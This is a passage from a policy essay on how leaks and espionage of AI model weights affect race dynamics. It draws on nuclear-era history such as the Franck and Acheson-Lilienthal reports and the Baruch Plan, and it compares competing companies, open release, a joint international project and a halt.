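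If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, a state with a 30 per cent chance of winning gambles whenever its enmity is above 0.4, while a state with a 2 per cent chance gambles only when its enmity is above about 0.91. A state that has caught up has more reason to wait, because it might win later with a version it understands, and it can get the same performance at less risk.

If the follower catches up, the shared risk falls when enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, but rises when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak. A theft could therefore make the race safer by bringing a desperate rival level with the leader. But it could also give a state that had no chance of winning just enough of one to gamble, and a partial leak seems more likely to do that than to produce a tie.

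This exception is real but hard to use, because a project would have to know how hostile and capable its rival was, and how far a particular leak would advance that rival. In both models, more enmity never makes a race safer, and the discovery of spying tends to create enmity. The exposure of Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control. A leader that wanted to calm a desperate rival could narrow the gap by sharing something openly, which would avoid the hostility that spying can provoke.

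In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan suggests that theft might also help by weakening the race, because nobody would gain much by paying to train a model if anyone could easily steal any model. This may be true in the extreme case he describes. But companies have kept paying for larger models even though free ones follow about four months behind, so it seems the race can stay fast despite a lot of leaking.

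### Using a standard that nobody meets

A requirement that no project satisfies can still be correct. If every design for a bridge fails the load test, engineers put off building the bridge rather than dismiss the test as unrealistic. Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion in 2017 when he said that there was no project a well-meaning researcher could join. Refusing to proceed is safest if the standard binds everyone, because a project that holds back alone may only let a less careful one build AGI first.

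The standard can also rank projects that all fail it. Yudkowsky used it this way when he judged that OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind in several respects and listed what DeepMind would have to change, including restricting its research to a silo and adopting adequate operational security. Those judgements are now nine years old, but the method still works. A project with a ten-month lead that loses six months to leaks is worse placed than one with a six-month lead that loses one, because it has four months left rather than five.

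The value of partial secrecy depends on how certain we are about *S*, the time the safety work will take. Suppose it is equally likely to take any time from zero to 24 months. Extending a project's effective lead from four months to eight then raises its chance of having enough time from 17 per cent to 33 per cent. If the work will certainly take at least 12 months, the same extension makes no difference. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's confidence that it will take at least that long has little use for partial secrecy, but anyone less certain should want as much of it as they can get without giving up too much else.

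Yudkowsky describes the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. He placed both companies near the bottom, where a single improvement hardly helps. He thought DeepMind might begin to move up the curve if it improved its closure, operational security, command and understanding of alignment together. On this view, choosing a project for its secrecy alone would be a mistake.

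Merging with a rival can reduce competition but weaken secrecy, because it brings in people the project hasn't screened. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer competitors usually means less pressure to cut safety. But Yudkowsky warns that when a project with adequate closure merges with one whose closure is weaker, the combined project has only the weaker closure.

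## Do leaks favour distributed development?

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb told the US government that it could not keep the secrets for long. They concluded that an international body should control the bomb, not that every country should have it. People who expect AI secrets to leak face a similar choice between international control and distributed development.

### What the atomic scientists proposed

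In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, warned in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could not protect the United States for "more than a few years". They argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940, and that after the war the project's scientists would scatter to universities and carry on with related work. They guessed that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten.

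The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, so the report's forecast was a good guess, though it barely covers espionage. If Holloway is right that the Soviets would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without their spies, the forecast came true partly because Fuchs passed them secrets.

Franck and colleagues advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, then negotiating an agreement with real controls. One option was to ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate isotopes on a large scale. Another was to let countries produce what they liked but account for every pound of uranium. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to keep the bomb secret for the time being, so that rivals would start late and have to guess whether it worked. The government did not take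 their advice, and it bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later.

A much more detailed plan followed in March 1946, when five consultants, including Oppenheimer, reported to the State Department. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) accepted that the American monopoly could not last and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would do all the dangerous work itself, including mining uranium, running the production plants and researching explosives. Countries could still run safe reactors and do other research under licence.

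The consultants had considered a simpler scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They decided that outlawing atomic energy would take "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" and still provide no security. Inspection alone could not work while countries competed in the same dangerous activities. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, an inspector who found a secret national mine would not need to work out what it was for.

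The plan spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have clear warning and time to respond. The United States would hand over its secrets in stages, starting with theory and leaving weapons technology until late. The consultants admitted that a dishonest country could use the early disclosures to speed up its own bomb, perhaps by a year or so, or not at all. Historians later estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union a similar amount of time.

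They accepted the risk because making bombs took plants and material as well as knowledge, so a Soviet physicist who learned how a reactor worked would still have had to build one. A similar trade would be far more dangerous in AI if it included model weights, because whoever receives the weights has the finished system.

### Why the plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch changed the American proposal before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up much. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium supplies and the state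 of their research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Soviet Union replied with a plan for countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months. The plan kept the veto and left each country to punish violations under its own laws. In December the American plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The talks continued until the Soviet atomic test of 1949, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957.

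News of Soviet spying had already hurt the plan's chances. In February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their report, newspapers revealed that Soviet atomic spies had been operating in Canada and the United States. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, support for international control fell sharply among the public and officials. Even some scientists backed away, amid rumours that a congressional committee was about to investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. The newspaper stories may have come from Groves, who opposed international control, or from someone in the FBI or the Justice Department.

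The leaks therefore pushed many Americans towards more secrecy, although the leaks had just shown how poorly secrecy worked. Opinion had already been contradictory in September 1945, when polls found that about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

The spy scare probably did not decide the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners, which Stalin saw as a basic threat. Many American officials also thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

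### Four alternatives to a single closed project

Several companies, backed to varying degrees by their governments, are competing to build the most capable AI, in a rough equivalent of an arms race. Some writers would try to stabilise this competition rather than end it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this proposal, each major power could attack its rivals' AI infrastructure, which would deter any of them from bidding for dominance with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The threat works only if each side can see roughly what the others are doing, so this kind of stability needs some secrets to leak.

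When Meta published the weights of its largest Llama model in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the policy partly by arguing that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies were skilled and most technology companies could not stop them. He argued that closure would mainly deprive the United States' allies and smaller companies of the models.

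A joint international project would be closer to the plan of 1946. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control in a 2024 paper, while conceding that governments would have to give up considerable sovereignty. Other proposals copy CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a looser arrangement, in which members would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and limit non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips.

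The last alternative is to stop or slow down. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised a public appeal in 2023 for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It organised another in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The table puts the same four questions to each alternative.

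| | What is left to steal? | How many places need guards? | Who can use a dangerous system? | How much time remains for safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Each company's weights and ideas | Every leading company and its contractors | Several companies, and anyone who robs one of them | The gap between the leader and the next company |
| Open release | Unreleased models and whatever methods the developer holds back | None for the released weights | Anyone with enough chips | None after release |
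| Joint project | As much as in any closed project | One site or a few, with staff from many countries | The members, and any successful thief | The gap between the project and its strongest outside rival |
| Halt | Existing models, and ideas that would help a cheat | Existing models, plus the chips that could train new ones | Nobody, unless someone cheats | As long as the halt lasts |

Competition gives thieves more targets. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 41 per cent. A merged project would have only one set of weights to guard and could spend five times as much on security. However, every spy interested in AI would then concentrate on that project, and any theft would be of the best system, whereas a theft from the fifth-best company would yield a less dangerous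 one.

A joint project inherits its members' security problems. Fuchs reached Los Alamos with the British mission after British vetting had missed him, and Khan got into a three-country enrichment programme through a Dutch subcontractor. But a leak does less harm if it goes to a member government that already has a right to the information. The bigger danger is that a member will copy the system and leave. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 could rely on other countries noticing if one seized a plant, but a member might copy the weights unnoticed.

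Controlling chips would restore part of that warning, because a country would need many chips to run thousands of copies. But a member that already had enough chips could desert without seizing anything, so a joint project that does not control its members' data centres gives up the main protection in the 1946 plan.

Even sharing only safety methods may expose secrets. Hatz describes a study in which Jeffrey Ding found that cooperation on the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, an AI company that explains in detail how it controls its best model may also reveal how the model works.

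A halt still needs some secrecy about the most efficient training methods, because inspectors looking for very large data centres could miss a cheat who had stolen or discovered such methods. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take only about 4,400 in three years. Research would presumably slow during a halt, so the drop would be smaller.

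### The case for distribution

The argument for spreading AI widely begins with the risk that people who believe in a leaky monopoly can overestimate how long it will last. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves used his access to secret information to persuade President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Secrecy rules stopped them from arguing the point openly, and the Soviet atomic test surprised most American planners.

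A government that expects its rivals to have the same AI within months can prepare by fixing the software that attackers would exploit and deciding in advance how to respond to an attack. This work is useful whether the rivals steal the system or build their own. A government that relies on a monopoly may put it off until after a spy has stolen the system.

Leaky secrecy also excludes law-abiding users more reliably than dangerous ones. A foreign intelligence service may get the weights of a closed model, while a university that wants to study the model's flaws, or a small country that wants to defend its hospitals from hackers, obeys the law and goes without. If the most dangerous users will get the system anyway, wide access at least lets the others catch up with them. This seems to be the strongest part of Zuckerberg's argument, and it is especially persuasive for a model that many states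 could easily steal.

Secrecy can also lead developers to race when they have no rival. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, points out that Hitler decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. The Manhattan Project's scientists didn't know this, and Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. More openness might have reassured them, but it might also have shown Germany that a bomb was practical.

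Rivals may even find it easier to agree when they are equals. Hatz reports the view of Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, rivals may reject any proposal that preserves a leading AI country's lead. But the United States and the Soviet Union took more than twenty years to reach that treaty, and they came close to nuclear war over Cuba before then.

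### The case against

Leaking a system to one state is very different from giving it to everyone. The Soviet Union stole the bomb's design but had no interest in publishing it. Zaidi and Dafoe date the first British test to 1952, the French to 1960 and the Chinese to 1964, so only three more countries tested a bomb in the fifteen years after the first Soviet test. Much of that delay is explained by the difficulty of making fissile material, whereas AI weights need only chips to run. Still, a state that has secretly copied a rival's best model has good reasons to keep it to itself, since sharing it would end the state's advantage and reveal the theft.

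A thief can pass secrets on to others, as Khan's sales to Iran and Libya show. But Libya did not start buying complete centrifuges until 1997, 22 years after Khan left the Netherlands. An open release is available on the same day to every government, criminal gang and reckless hobbyist with enough chips, and the developer cannot take it back.

Many of the leaks on record were also partial. Ding got designs for computers, and whoever broke into OpenAI's forum got details from discussions. A company that responds by publishing its weights gives away something neither thief got. Even if a spy will eventually get everything, publishing now gives up whatever time is left before that happens, and a project may need only one more year of secrecy.

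Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the same leaks as a reason for tighter security. His essay *Situational Awareness* argues that stolen algorithmic breakthroughs will soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that a healthy lead gives the United States a margin for getting safety right. He and Zuckerberg both thought in 2024 that the laboratories were easy to steal from, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on better security being achievable in time, while Zuckerberg's depends on its being mostly hopeless.

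The choice is less stark for a model that already has comparable open competitors. Guarding it protects the company's business but does little for public safety, because a thief could download something equally capable. A policy of releasing a model only after others have matched it would provide much of the access that supporters of openness want. It would not satisfy people who think outsiders need the newest systems to defend themselves, and it would fail if developers treated each other's releases as permission for their own.

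### From leaks to a halt

People who think any leak would be fatal can draw a third conclusion. If a system would cause a catastrophe in careless hands, and no project can keep it out of them until the safety work is finished, then nobody should build it yet. On this argument, a better-behaved company would not solve the problem, because the system could still leak from a company with excellent intentions.

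Yudkowsky thinks that a leak of working code to several governments would very probably end in disaster, which is a reason to halt development. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue mainly that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even a project that never leaked would kill everyone. Someone more optimistic about the safety work could still support a halt because of leaks alone, if they expected the work to take longer than the secrets would last.

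The argument's weakest step is the assumption that a halt would hold better than secrecy. If one careful country stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one gets the system first and does not need to steal it. A halt therefore needs the cooperation that failed in 1946, including inspections that rivals would find intrusive. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report expressed doubt that governments could eliminate the human thirst for knowledge by policing it.

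That objection is weaker against a halt limited to very large training runs. The consultants objected to outlawing atomic energy in all its forms, but they were willing to ban every country from mining uranium or making bombs. Data centres are also physical and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something to look for. And a temporary delay could be worth having if politics improved in the meantime. *Are you really in a race?* asks whether the world might have agreed to control the bomb if nobody had built one until after Stalin's death in 1953. Nobody can answer that, and worse leaders could equally well come to power during a delay.

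The danger of a leaked system matters at least as much as the likelihood of a leak. The table below uses invented figures to show this. It assumes that a closed project never misuses its own system but has a 50 per cent chance of losing the weights to one thief. The other columns show the risk if five or 1,000 groups have the system. The figures on the left give each holder's independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

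| Chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe | Closed project that leaks half the time | Five holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 41% | Over 99% |
| Certain | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who believes the top row can reasonably favour open release, because secrecy prevents very little harm and denies many people a useful tool. In the second row, a closed project that fails half the time is still over a thousand times safer than wide release. In the bottom row, the outcome is intolerable in every column, and a halt is the only sensible choice if it can work. People who hold these three views could all accept the same account of the Fuchs, Snowden and Ding cases.

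The table leaves out defence. If most of the 1,000 holders used the system to stop the few who misused it, the last column would be too high, and supporters of openness think this is often the case. Such defence is more likely to work against hacking, where defenders can use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit, than against a system that its owner cannot control.

Security matters most to people who think a leak would be fatal, the view in the last row of the table. For them, cutting the chance of a leak from 50 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the closed project's risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. In the second row, the same cut lowers the risk only from 0.05 per cent to 0.001 per cent. People who hold the last row's view therefore also have the most reason to refuse to start the project without good security.
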